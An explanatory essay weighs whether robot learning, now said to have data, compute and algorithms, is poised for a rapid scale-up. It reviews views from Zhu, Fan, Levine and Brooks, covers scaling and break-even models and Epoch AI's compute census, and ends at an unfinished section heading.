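# Data, compute and algorithms in robot learning: does having all three predict a rapid scale-up?

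## The claim that robot learning is ready to scale

In robot learning, a machine learns skills from data, whereas a conventional factory robot repeats motions that an engineer programmed step by step. Since about 2024, a number of researchers in robot learning, many of them at companies that sell robots, chips or robot-control models, have argued that the field is roughly where language models were in 2020. Language models improved quickly once developers had a suitable algorithm, a large supply of text and enough computer chips. These researchers say that robots now have, or will soon have, their own versions of all three, and that a rapid scale-up should follow.

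The three-part wording goes back at least to November 2024, when Yuke Zhu, in *Data Pyramid and Data Flywheel for Robotic Foundation Models*, drew a triangle with large language models in the middle and algorithms, data and hardware at the corners. In a second triangle, he replaced the language models with "robotic foundation models", which are large general models that developers adapt to many robots and tasks. Zhu teaches at the University of Texas at Austin and helps lead humanoid-robot research at the chipmaker NVIDIA. His slides were hopeful, but one included the note that humanoid robotics "is still incredibly hard".

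A year and a half later, in a June 2026 keynote at the ICRA robotics conference, Zhu said that robot bodies were maturing and learning algorithms were becoming easier to scale, but that data remained the core bottleneck and nobody had yet found the final recipe. *UT Austin朱玉可* (陈, 2026) is an edited Chinese translation of the keynote.

Jim Fan, Zhu's colleague at NVIDIA, is bolder. He argues that the playbook for robotics "is already written" because robots will follow language models stage by stage, according to the organisers' abstract for his July 2026 talk in Paris (RAISE Summit, *Robotics*, 2026). He had given another version of the talk, "Robotics: Endgame", at Sequoia's investor conference that April (*AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026) lists his stages. GPT-3, in 2020, learned to predict the next word in a vast body of text. InstructGPT, in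 2022, added training on human examples and ratings. In 2024 o1 added practice by trial and error, and by 2026 AI systems were running their own research.

Fan's robot version starts with a model that predicts the next frames of a video instead of the next word. A small amount of recorded hand and robot movement then teaches the model which motions go with which frames. Next, the robot practises in simulated copies of real rooms, which a developer can scan with a phone, and in the last stage robots run their own experiments. He expects robots to pass a "physical Turing test" within two to three years, meaning that an observer could not tell whether a person or a robot had done a task.

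Comparisons between robotics and language models are hard to check. In September 2024, in Sequoia's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab and Jensen Huang’s Prediction*, Fan hoped for a "GPT-3 moment" within two to three years, or by September 2027. In July 2026 he spoke of a GPT-2 moment, and in the same week likened robotics to language models in 2020, the year of GPT-3. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been less consistent. Goldman (2026), in *A year ago, Nvidia’s Jensen Huang said the ‘ChatGPT moment’ for robotics*, noted that Huang had described the "ChatGPT moment" as around the corner and, a year later, as "nearly here". Yet 卜, in *英伟达差点破产后，黄仁勋悟出了创业最重要的一课*, quotes him as saying that it happened several years ago, when Nvidia first generated a video of a hand picking up a glass. Fan's 2024 comparison did include a test. He wanted a model that understands "open" well enough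 to open a door, a window, a bottle and a phone, each of which requires a different motion.

In *Sergey Levine*, a long 2026 interview with Ryan Peterman, Levine makes a weaker form of the claim. He co-founded Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose robot models. He divides progress in machine learning into two phases: researchers first work out which design improves as it grows, and only then does an industrial effort make it bigger. Language models went through this when transformers replaced the LSTM, an older design that worked tolerably but scaled worse. Levine thinks robotics is still in the first phase. He sees the pieces coming together and expects useful deployment in less than ten years, but he warns against treating today's demonstrations, including his own company's, as evidence of what scale can do.

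If Fan is right that the playbook is already written, a curve fitted to today's robot models is some evidence of how later models will perform. If Levine is right, the curves will change as designs change, and he says the field has not reached the stage of predictable scaling.

### Four inputs under three names

In Zhu's first triangle, "hardware" almost certainly means the chips that train the model, since a language model has no body, though the slide doesn't define the word. In the robot triangle, it means a "humanoid robot platform for broad applications". Compute, the computer processing that trains the model, appears there in the algorithms corner, where he asks for learning models that "scale with data and compute". The claim thus has four inputs under three names: data, compute, algorithms and the robot body. Because "hardware" can mean either chips or the robot body, someone who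 says that "the hardware exists" may be right about the chips but wrong about the robot's hands.

In 2024 Fan counted compute among NVIDIA's strengths but said that humanoid bodies were "not there yet", though he expected affordable ones in two to three years. Levine told Peterman that robot bodies are in many ways good enough already, and that the harder problem is deciding what to do in a changing environment. His favourite example is ALOHA, a research system in which a pair of hobbyist arms, at about $7,000 each, learned to put batteries in a remote control and a shoe on a mannequin's foot. ALOHA is not a humanoid, so his version of the claim does not depend on one.

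Zhu lists versatility, falling cost and safety among the reasons to build humanoids, and adds that a robot shaped like a person can learn from the enormous stock of recordings of people. Fan makes the same argument about hands, since the internet has many videos of five-fingered hands and very few of robot grippers. Both see the body partly as a way of getting data, so a weakness in the body would also reduce the supply of data.

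The idea that AI progress depends on data, compute and algorithms is older than its use in robotics. In "AI and Compute" (2018), OpenAI named algorithmic innovation, data and compute as the factors driving AI, then focused on compute because it was the easiest to quantify. Ben Buchanan's "The AI Triad" (2020), written for people in national security policy, describes machine learning systems as using computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. Both works describe what drives AI progress, but neither specifies how much of each input would guarantee rapid progress. The claim about robotics adds the assumption that such a threshold exists, which needs its own evidence.

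### How a robot learns from one demonstration

A policy is the trained model that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. One policy in Zhu's slides takes in pictures from a left, a right and a wrist camera, the positions of the arm's joints and gripper, and an instruction such as "press stop to turn off the microwave". If an operator steers the arm through that task for 20 seconds while a computer records 20 times a second, the recording holds 400 moments. Each pairs what the robot sensed with the movement the operator made next.

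Training uses each pair as a question with a known answer. The policy sees the pictures, joint positions and instruction, and predicts a movement. The computer compares this with the operator's movement and adjusts the policy's weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the next prediction lands closer. In its simplest form the quantity to reduce is

L(θ) = average over recorded moments of ‖π_θ(o, l) − a‖²

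where o is what the robot sensed, l the instruction, a the operator's movement, π the policy and θ its weights.

A toy case with one joint and one weight shows the correction. Suppose the camera picture is reduced to the number 2, and the policy multiplies it by a weight of 0.6 to predict a turn of 1.2 degrees. The operator turned the joint 2.0 degrees, so the squared error is 0.64. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1.2 − 2.0) × 2 = −3.2, so a slightly larger weight would reduce the error. A small step of 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.16 raises the weight to 0.76, and the prediction becomes 1.52 degrees. Real training does this for millions or billions of weights at once, across many demonstrations. Researchers call the method behaviour cloning because the policy learns to copy the operator's actions.

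In NVIDIA's GR00T, as Zhu described it in the keynote that 陈 translated, a model already trained on images and text processes the scene and the instruction and passes its output to a second network, which generates the movements. Researchers call a policy built on such a model a vision-language-action model, or VLA. GR00T's second network uses diffusion. In training, the computer adds random noise to a recorded movement and the network learns to remove it, so it can then generate a new movement starting from noise. Robots with more than about 40 or 50 joints usually need a third part, a whole-body controller that turns these movements into commands for every joint. Zhu's 2024 slides put the speed of such a three-part system at roughly one decision a second for the first model, 20 to 50 for the second network and 500 to 1,000 for the controller.

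Developers usually pretrain a model on a large mixed dataset, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set from one robot or task. Mixing data from different robots takes little special engineering. Levine's team has its model output a fixed-length list of numbers and fills the spare places with zeros when a robot has fewer joints.

Developers can measure the result in two ways. Validation loss is the prediction error on recordings held back from training, and measuring it requires no robot. Success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the task. A policy with a low validation loss can still have a low success rate, because each movement of a real robot changes the next camera picture. A small error can therefore move the arm into a position that no operator recorded, where the policy has no example to copy.

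### Where the training data come from

Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot while its sensors and movements are recorded, gives exactly the pairs that behaviour cloning needs, on the body that will do the work. But it is slow. Fan points out that a robot cannot collect more than 24 hours of data a day, and humanoid.guide reports that he puts the practical figure at about three. People can also collect data without a robot by doing the task with a handheld, robot-style gripper that carries a camera, and software recovers the motion. Egocentric video, which people film with a head-mounted camera while they work, is even cheaper and far more varied, but it contains no motor commands, so software has to estimate wrist and finger positions and treat those as the movements.

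Simulation produces data on both movements and their consequences, and more chips produce more data. Fan told Sequoia that a simulator can run 10,000 times faster than real time. Simulators can also multiply human demonstrations. Zhu's slides describe DexMimicGen, which cuts five of them into pieces and recombines the pieces in new scenes to make 1,000. But policies trained in simulation lose performance when they run on a real robot, a problem called the sim-to-real gap. Fan concedes that some gap will always remain and that simulated scenes are less varied than the world. Even so, by July 2026 he was saying that "compute now equals environment equals data". If that were fully true, data would no longer be a separate input.

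The last source is the robot's own practice, in which it attempts a task, receives a score and learns from both successes and failures. Levine sees this kind of reinforcement learning as the way to raise a robot's reliability from 95% to nearly 100%, a problem he calls unsolved.

Researchers disagree about the order in which to use these kinds of data. Zhu puts human video at the base of his "data pyramid", with simulation in the middle and a thin layer of real robot data on top. He told the ICRA audience that robot data made up under 1% of the total in one NVIDIA project, EgoScale. Levine thinks the order should be reversed. In work he described to Peterman, colleagues added human video to models already trained to control robots. A model trained on little robot data represented human and robot actions separately, while one trained on a lot of data from many kinds of robot grouped them by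 task. This is suggestive, but it comes from plots of the models' internal features rather than a direct comparison of the two orders of training. The order matters because filming people at work costs far less than steering robots. If human video helps only models already trained on a large robot dataset, the claim that "the data exist" is much weaker than the hours of available video suggest.

### Larger runs, better robots, more robots

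"Scale-up" can mean larger training runs, more capable robots, or more robots doing paid work. People who make or dispute the claim often switch between these meanings, even though each requires different evidence.

Training scale-up is the easiest to bring about, because a developer with enough money can do it. Company disclosures would confirm it if they showed successive models using many times more data and more floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute). Some growth is already visible. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that NVIDIA trained GR00T 2, which it introduced in November 2026, on data that included 100,000 hours of egocentric video. If the largest runs stopped growing for a few years although developers had chips to spare, that would be evidence against a scale-up and would point to a shortage of something else, most likely data.

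Capability scale-up means that robots do more tasks reliably, including with objects and in places absent from their training. GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 test tasks at least once without any demonstration of the task, averaged 71% success with one demonstration per task and reached 95% with five. The first result could include tasks the robot usually fails, because one success in ten attempts would count. Success rates on unfamiliar tasks, measured over many attempts, would confirm the claim in this sense if they kept rising with each larger training run. The claim would fail if those rates levelled off, even if training runs kept growing and validation loss kept falling.

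Spectacular demonstrations are poor evidence for or against readiness to scale. *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that executives at a conference called parkour and backflips misleading signs of progress. Levine explains that a backflip on flat ground depends mostly on the robot's own body, while picking up a cup depends on everything around it. Even in one of his company's better demonstrations, in which a robot made espresso for 13 hours and wiped up its own spills, a person updated the robot's instruction about every five minutes. He would count it as a major milestone if a robot went into a setting it had not trained for and improved through its own experience until it was useful, instead of stalling at around 50%.

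Shipments are a poor measure of deployment. 刘 (2026), in *具身智能规模化前夜，NVIDIA在修一条所有人都要走的路*, reports that Chinese makers shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, over twice the world total for 2025. The buyers mostly wanted them for research, display and data collection. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said that factories had not adopted robots widely because the robots are less efficient than people and cope badly with variation. It would confirm the claim if more customers paid for robots because of the work they do, ordered more of them, and ran them with little human supervision. Rising shipments to laboratories and trade shows would not confirm it, and pilot projects that customers let lapse would count against it.

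Levine expects robots in orderly workplaces now or within a year, and in homes a few years after that. If he is wrong, he thinks the most likely reason will be poor reliability. The first version of ChatGPT was useful despite its mistakes because a person could rephrase the question and try again, but a robot loses most of its value if it needs someone to help it try again.

Much of the claim rests on the hope that deployment will feed training. Zhu calls this the data flywheel: working robots produce data, the data improve the policy, and the better policy puts more robots to work. He expects it eventually to invert his pyramid, so that robots in the field supply most of the data. Data would then be partly a result of the scale-up they are supposed to explain. Levine accepts the loop but says that how much it yields depends on variety. Robots can start sooner in an orderly workplace but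 gain less from each hour, while homes offer far more variety but require far more competence before the first robot can go in. At the orderly extreme, a robot on a car assembly line might record a million welds a month and learn from them only how to weld cars.

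## Arguments for and against the prediction

The argument that a rapid scale-up will follow because data, compute and algorithms all exist depends on several unstated assumptions. It assumes that robot policies improve when developers train them with more data, more compute and better algorithms, and that some developer can train far larger models by combining all three, since they are now available. It also assumes that the larger models will do work that customers pay for, and that the robots those customers buy will supply data for the next round of training. Finally, it assumes that nothing else a robot needs, such as a better hand or a sense of touch, will hold it back.

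Few roboticists doubt that more data, more compute and better algorithms help. They disagree about how much progress is possible when one of the three lags behind, and about whether robots can cover their own costs early enough to support their further training.

### How data, compute and algorithms combine

Let D, C and A stand for data, compute and algorithms, in units chosen so that one unit of each supports one unit of capability. In a bottleneck model,

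capability = min(D, C, A)

so the scarcest input sets the level and any surplus of the others sits idle. In a substitutable model,

capability = D^a × C^b × A^c

where the exponents a, b and c, usually well below 1, give the strength of each input. More of any input then always helps, though by less and less.

Suppose a developer has one unit of data, one unit of compute and plenty of good algorithms, and then increases its compute 100-fold. In the bottleneck model, capability doesn't change, because there is still only one unit of data. In the substitutable model with b = 0.1, capability rises by a factor of 100^0.1, or about 1.6. Doubling it through compute alone would take about 1,000 times the original compute. If the developer then increases its data tenfold, capability rises tenfold in the bottleneck model, because there is already enough compute to use the extra data. In the substitutable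 model with a = 0.3, it doubles.

The prediction of a sudden scale-up depends on something like the bottleneck model. If compute could easily substitute for data, robotics would have advanced gradually on compute alone, and the arrival of the last input would not cause a sudden change. But the same model implies that a single missing input prevents the scale-up. Robot developers could buy far more compute than they now use for training, but under this model the extra compute would not help until they had the data.

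Real training probably lies between the bottleneck model and the substitutable one. Economists describe this range with an elasticity of substitution, which is 0 in the bottleneck model and 1 in the substitutable one. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists the right form of model for data as an open question, partly because AI firms don't publish what they train on. Estimates can also depend heavily on the unit of measurement. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI firms can substitute between researchers and compute. The elasticity was 2.58, which means easy substitution, when compute was measured as all research compute, but about zero when it was measured as the number of near-frontier experiments it could run.

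The same problem arises with robot data, because a developer can count either hours or distinct situations. Successive moments in a robot recording are so alike that much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). A million hours could therefore be a large D when measured in hours but a small one when measured in distinct situations.

To tell the models apart, an experimenter has to raise compute or model size at several fixed amounts of data. In the substitutable model, the percentage gain is the same at every amount of data. In the bottleneck model, there is a gain only when data are plentiful.

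In language models, extra compute made up for limited data only up to a point. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models while varying compute and the number of passes over the same text. Up to four passes worked almost as well as training on new text. Beyond that, the benefit of extra compute shrank, eventually to zero. *Mind to Hand* (2025) reports that a scaling law of this kind closely predicted the validation loss of a robot model trained on limited data, but validation loss does not measure success rates.

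The nearest robot equivalent is *WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained 50 policies on simulated kitchen tasks, using five data sizes and five model sizes with two runs of each combination. Going from 44 million to 219 million parameters cut the error in predicted movements by about 5% with 50 demonstrations per task, and by about 23% with 2,900. A gain that grows with the data points towards the bottleneck model. Raising the data 58-fold added 33 to 39 percentage points to success rates, while making the model 34 times larger added 5 to 9, with no consistent gain beyond 219 million parameters. These results call for caution because the simulator made its demonstrations by altering a fixed set of human ones, so the extra data partly repeated what was already there.

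*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) tested the reverse, adding pretraining data under a fixed compute budget. Movement error fell steadily, and success on five real-robot tasks in unfamiliar conditions improved. Compute was evidently not the limiting input, but both models predict a gain from more data in that case, so the result doesn't favor either.

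Returns may diminish even if all three inputs grow together. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) found that for most small and medium computer-vision systems, doubling data, training and model size less than doubled performance. Returns diminished more slowly for harder tasks. Nobody has shown that robot control behaves the same way, but having all three inputs does not by itself imply a rapid scale-up.

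### Enough for what, and available to whom

A developer can have enough data to begin scaling without having enough to reach useful competence. Levine drew this distinction in 2025 in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Levine's company would need 100 or 1,000 times more data. Levine replied that nobody knows, and that he cares about the amount needed to get started, meaning enough to put robots into work that produces more data.

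Earlier in the interview, Patel had asked why Levine's team didn't hire 100 times more operators straight away. Levine's answer is one of the better arguments against the simple version of the claim. If a robot can do ten tasks and its developer wants it to do 100, collecting more of the same data will probably work. Scale may also bring robustness, speed and sensible behaviour in odd situations. But his team doesn't yet know which data to collect for these, in which settings, or which methods would make use of it, so it can't simply pay for the right data.

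Estimates of the full amount of data needed are very large. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the parcel-sorting robot company Ambi Robotics, puts the text and images used to train a large vision-language model at about 100,000 years of human reading and viewing. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year. The 100,000 hours of video used to train GR00T 2 come to about 11 years, and they show people rather than robots. But Goldberg's comparison assumes that a robot needs as much experience as a language model needs text, and Levine says it is unknown how much a robot needs.

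The roboticist Chris Paxton calculated this differently in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on his blog, itcanthink. He assumed that a robot GPT needs 2 trillion tokens, the small units of text or data that a model reads, and that a robot yields ten useful tokens a second. One robot working nonstop would take over 6,000 years to collect them. He multiplied by ten to allow for idle and uninformative time and rounded up to 70,000 years, or 70 years for a fleet of 1,000 robots. He then divided by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, which gave 0.7 years.

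That last step overestimates the combined data. Each year of robot data, plus ten years of simulation and ten of video, makes 21 years in all, not 100, so the fleet would need about 3.3 years. He says he is unsure whether the three kinds of data can be added together at all, since the hard part may be the contact between gripper and object, which only real robots record properly. If so, the fleet would still need 70 years.

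Inputs can also be "available" in the sense that they exist somewhere, even if a developer can't get hold of them. Factories run robots around the clock, but Goldberg says that they save little of the data, and that most of it is repetitive. Paxton guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year on varied tasks would be a billion-dollar project, which perhaps two American humanoid companies and no university could afford. *Physical AI* points out that a count of training compute leaves out the separate costs of robot time, operators and resetting the scene after each attempt.

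Pooling data across companies is the remaining difficulty, and Paxton thinks it is the biggest. Companies refuse to share their data because they see it as protection against competitors. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests exclusive deals, in which an AI developer trains on one firm's data and the resulting model works only for that firm. Firms would then not have to share data with competitors, but learning would be slower than with a common pool.

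On the other side, collecting data has become much cheaper. Paxton's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* (itcanthink) credits ALOHA and the handheld gripper with starting the current boom, because they made it easy to gather a fairly large dataset. A complete mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what one research arm cost when Paxton was a student.

### The data flywheel and its break-even condition

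If nobody can afford to collect enough data, robots might collect it while doing paid work, but they have to be useful first. In the abstract for a New York University seminar, *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Goldberg writes that industry will adopt robots that show a "real return on investment", and that those robots can then start the flywheel of deployment and data collection.

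A fleet of 1,000 robots would record 3,000 hours a day if each ran for the three hours that Fan considers practical for teleoperation, and 20,000 if each ran for the 20 hours that the research group Epoch AI uses as its example of a working robot. At the higher rate, the fleet would match the 100,000 hours behind GR00T 2 in five days and pass 7 million hours, or about 830 years, in twelve months. It would still need 120 years to record Goldberg's 100,000 years, while a fleet of 100,000 robots would need a little over one.

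Whether such a fleet can pay for itself depends on a simple inequality. A robot breaks even when

h × r × w ≥ K + m × w

where h is its working hours a day, r its speed compared with a person, w the hourly wage it replaces, K its daily cost and m the hours of human help it needs each day. Epoch AI puts robots at 3 to 10 times slower than people. Take a robot at a quarter of human speed, a $20 wage and, purely for illustration, a daily cost of $60. Twenty hours of robot work replace five hours of human work, worth $100. That leaves $40, enough for two hours of help. At a tenth of human speed the work is worth $40, and the robot loses money even if it never needs anyone.

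A fleet that falls short of break-even still collects data. If each robot needs four hours of help a day instead of two, it loses $40 a day, and the fleet loses about $15 million a year. But each robot still records 20 hours a day, at a net cost of $2 an hour. Teleoperating the same robot for three hours would cost $120 a day for the robot and operator, or $40 an hour. A rich developer might therefore sensibly run the fleet at a loss to get cheap data. The flywheel needs to break even only if it has to run without outside money. Breaking even matters more as the fleet grows, because at 100,000 robots the same loss per robot adds up to about $1.5 billion a year.

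Cheap hours of robot data may also be less useful for training, as Levine warned about orderly workplaces. Ambi's machines sort parcels by themselves, but drop one a few times an hour, and a person then steps in. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, which Ambi then used to teach stacking. Goldberg credits the machines' reliability to combining learned models with conventional engineering. He recommends that others do the same, starting where the objects vary but the task doesn't, then moving to related skills. Ambi is the best existing case of paid work producing robot data at scale, but stacking is closely related to sorting, and 22 years of data is far less than 100,000 years.

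Another way around the condition is to sell something that customers want before it can act alone. haoruxue's *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* gives the example of Tesla, whose buyers wanted an electric car and supplied driving data as a by-product. A home robot steered by a remote worker could also supply data this way, if customers pay enough to cover the cost of the worker.

Estimates of how quickly a flywheel would improve a robot are still mostly guesswork. *Teach and Grow* (2026) observes that existing robot scaling laws describe how a policy improves before deployment, or how extra computation helps within a single attempt, but not how a robot improves as it keeps learning new skills from its own work.

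### Does robot data leave out touch?

Rodney Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, thinks these are the wrong three inputs, or at least that the data are the wrong kind. Brooks ran a robotics group at MIT, and his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. He has a stake in the argument because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

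He argues that the successes robot developers want to repeat, in speech recognition, image labelling and language models, came from huge datasets, but only after people had worked out how to capture each signal and keep what matters in it. Telephone engineers learned which parts of a voice a listener needs, cameras and image formats preserve what the eye needs, and writing stores language itself. Touch has no such tradition, and there is no standard way to record it, store it or play it back.

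Human hands rely heavily on touch. Brooks cites work from 1979 that counted about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. In the bottleneck model, touch data is an input near zero, so more video data adds nothing.

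The match video doesn't show that a learner who never had touch must fail, because the woman in it learned the task with touch before losing it, and she still lit the match. When a reader made a similar point about a woman born without a sense of touch, Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and wouldn't meet the demands of factory work. His better example is reaching into a bag and picking out the right object by feel, where a camera has no view of the object.

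One reply to Brooks is that people can record touch. A group at MIT fixed a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer's fingers drive the robot's fingers, and the system records the robot's touch readings along with its movements. Brooks praised this as a step beyond video, then corrected his description to say that the wearer feels resistance at the joints, not contact on the fingertips. An earlier team built a cheap glove from readily available materials that records touch across the hand. Even so, its makers wrote in *Learning dexterity from humans* that touch datasets on the scale of the big image collections did not exist. The gloves show that touch can be recorded, so Brooks is right that a large stock of touch data is missing, but wrong if he means that nobody can build one.

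Robots that manage without touch are more damaging to Brooks's case. He had illustrated human dexterity with a list of 15 household tasks by his colleague Benjie Holson, who expected the hardest to take a year or more. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that Levine's company had done 11 of them within about three months. Its robots turned a key in a lock, spread peanut butter and scrubbed a greasy pan with simple two-fingered grippers and no force sensing. Holson had chosen several of the tasks because he thought they needed force feedback or many-fingered hands. He conceded, "I was wrong on all those counts" (robotsandstartups, *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*).

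His explanation is that a wrist camera lets a robot see the effects of force, such as the rubber on its fingers bending, the knife dipping or the bread squashing, and the policy learns to respond to them. If so, vision partly substitutes for touch, and touch is not an absolute bottleneck.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), however, reports a modest average success rate of 52%, with under nine hours of new data for most tasks. An otherwise similar model without the company's robot pretraining succeeded at none of the tasks, which is good evidence that robot data is valuable. Holson cautions that a different table, lamp or sock might make the policy fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times more data. He has nevertheless cut his estimate of the time until home robots arrive from at least 15 years to at least six.

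Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, give the dispute a more exact form. They trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as putting a peg in a hole, and varied both the number of demonstrations N and the tolerance P that the task allowed. For any given success rate, the data fitted

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where m and n are constants and c is a limit that the robot cannot pass. As the tolerance shrinks towards c, the demonstrations needed grow without bound. Their fit implies that doubling the data cut failures by about 39% when the peg had 10 millimetres of clearance, but only about 12% at 4 millimetres. The limit for this task was 2.35 millimetres. Better demonstrations lowered it, and so did adding a wrist camera.

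This supports Brooks's general point, because beyond a certain level of precision only better sensing or better teaching helps. It also supports his critics, since the sensor that helped was a camera. It leaves open whether cameras can reach the precision that factories want. When a reader suggested that slow robots could still be useful, Brooks answered that speed wasn't his objection and that current approaches will not learn the tasks at all. Results on Holson's list already count against that prediction. The narrower claim, that robots without touch will fail where they can't see, still stands.

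### Could frontier models bypass the robot-data route?

All of these arguments assume that robots improve by training on robot data. Amelia Michael questions this in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, an August 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. She uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable general-purpose language and multimodal systems.

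New frontier models currently do little to improve robots, because the small, freely available vision-language model inside a typical VLA is already good enough for its role. That model had 3 billion parameters in one of Physical Intelligence's policies and 7 billion in one from Figure, a humanoid robot maker.

Michael thinks this could change in two ways once frontier models pass some threshold of capability. A frontier model might control the robot, most likely making the decisions while smaller policies handle the fast movements. Language models already steer some robots this way. Or a frontier model might help researchers train robot models by building simulators that reproduce friction accurately, working out the missing movements in existing video, or inventing better training methods.

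If either route worked, robotics would move to a different scaling curve rather than progress faster along its present one. A scaling law fitted to teleoperation data would then underestimate progress, even if it fitted that data well. In the earlier models, a large enough improvement in A makes each hour of existing data more useful or lets simulation turn compute into data.

Forethought, a research organisation, makes a broader version of this case. It expects AI that has automated its own research to invent algorithms that learn from as little data as people do. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the same learning algorithm mastered both games, so Forethought argues that an algorithm developed on computer tasks should carry over to physical ones. If 1,000 people in a given job recorded their work for four months, such an algorithm would have about 300 years of experience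 to learn from. The argument depends on a very large prior advance in AI research, and Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever need as little data as people do. The recordings would also come from screens and head-mounted cameras, so they would contain no touch data, and Brooks's objection would apply unless cameras prove to be enough.

Michael herself calls it a very real possibility that capable robots need more data than a frontier model can get without someone collecting it, including through tedious teleoperation. She notes that coding agents, though useful in neighbouring fields, haven't yet sped up robotics dramatically. Ordinary VLA training could also succeed first and make the bypass irrelevant. The closest example of the bypass she found was a Figure robot that learned to navigate from human video alone. But Figure appears to have filmed the video specially,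 and the system that moved the robot's body still came from teleoperation and simulation.

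## How much compute and data robot training has today

If the scarcest input sets the pace, as in the bottleneck model, then measuring each input is a direct way to check whether robotics is ready to scale. Compute is easier to measure, because a researcher can estimate a training run's FLOP from the model's size and the amount of data it processed. Data is harder because developers count it in hours, clips or robot attempts, and an hour of a person filming their kitchen isn't worth the same as an hour of a robot working in one.

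### Epoch AI's census of compute

The best count of training compute is Epoch AI's 2025 census. Epoch drew candidates from two public reading lists of robotics papers, its own database of AI models and suggestions from two robotics experts, then added some notable work that these had missed. It kept only models that their developers had tested on a real robot handling objects, which left 26 with an estimate of training compute. It fitted a trend line to the 14 that were among the five largest when they were released, and a second line to the largest AI models of any kind since 2018.

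In early August 2025, the trend line for robot models was at about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute and the general trend line was at about 2.2 × 10^26, roughly 100 times higher. The fit is loose, and taking opposite ends of Epoch's two 90% intervals gives a gap of 13 to 540 times. Both lines grew by a factor of between four and five each year, so robot models weren't catching up. If anything, they had lost ground since the start of 2018, when the gap was about 44 times.

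Epoch counts all the compute used to train any parameter that affects the robot's actions. For RT-2, a 2023 policy from Google DeepMind, that includes the vision-language model it started from and the two older models inside that one. The total is a reasonable measure of what a policy has learned, since a model that can recognise a mug has a head start in picking one up, but it greatly overstates the compute used for robot training. The largest totals in the census, 2.5 × 10^24, are for two 2022 systems built on Google's language model PaLM. Epoch treats one of them as an outlier because its language model was frozen and learned nothing from the robot.

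For 10 of the 26 models, Epoch could separate out the compute spent on robot training. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 used the most, about 10^23 FLOP, including training on synthetic and simulated data. That is about a sixth of the model's total compute and about 2,000 times below the general line. An H100, a standard AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, so 1,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would finish 10^23 FLOP in about three days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140,000.

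These numbers partly support the comparison with language models around 2020. Epoch estimates that training took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3, so the robot-specific part of GR00T N1.5's training used about 50 times as much compute as GPT-2 and a third as much as GPT-3.

Epoch infers from the gap that there is a compute overhang, meaning compute that developers could use at once if another shortage eased. Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train far larger models, so Epoch thinks these companies lack a good use for more chips in robotics, and names scarce data and hardware limits as likely reasons. The inference is persuasive for Google, NVIDIA and Meta, but weaker for companies such as Physical Intelligence and Figure, which have no frontier model to compare with. Epoch has not measured the cause of the gap, and its case that data is the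 shortage rests on private correspondence with experts and on public commentary.

Speed is another possible cause, because a robot needs its next movement within a fraction of a second, which discourages very large models. 易 (2026), *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, reports that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra takes 18.56 seconds per decision on a robot benchmark, while the fast version of GR00T 2 needs about 0.12 seconds to predict a movement. If speed keeps robot models small, more data alone won't use all the spare chips, although a developer can train a large model and then teach a small, fast one to copy it.

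Epoch's census omits most models whose compute it couldn't estimate to within a factor of about 30, including Google's Gemini Robotics. Epoch searched papers and industry news up to July 2025 for signs of larger runs but found nothing convincing. The census also excludes compute that developers use for simulations or for generating training data. NVIDIA made some of GR00T N1's training data with its Cosmos video models, the largest of which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 20 times the total Epoch counted for GR00T N1. If Fan is right that compute is turning into data, the compute used for simulation and data generation will grow fastest.

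Epoch AI doesn't seem to have updated its 100-fold figure, which is more than a year old. Its *Data Insights* lists no new robot count among its entries from mid-September to early December 2026. Meanwhile, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### Hours in hand and hours promised

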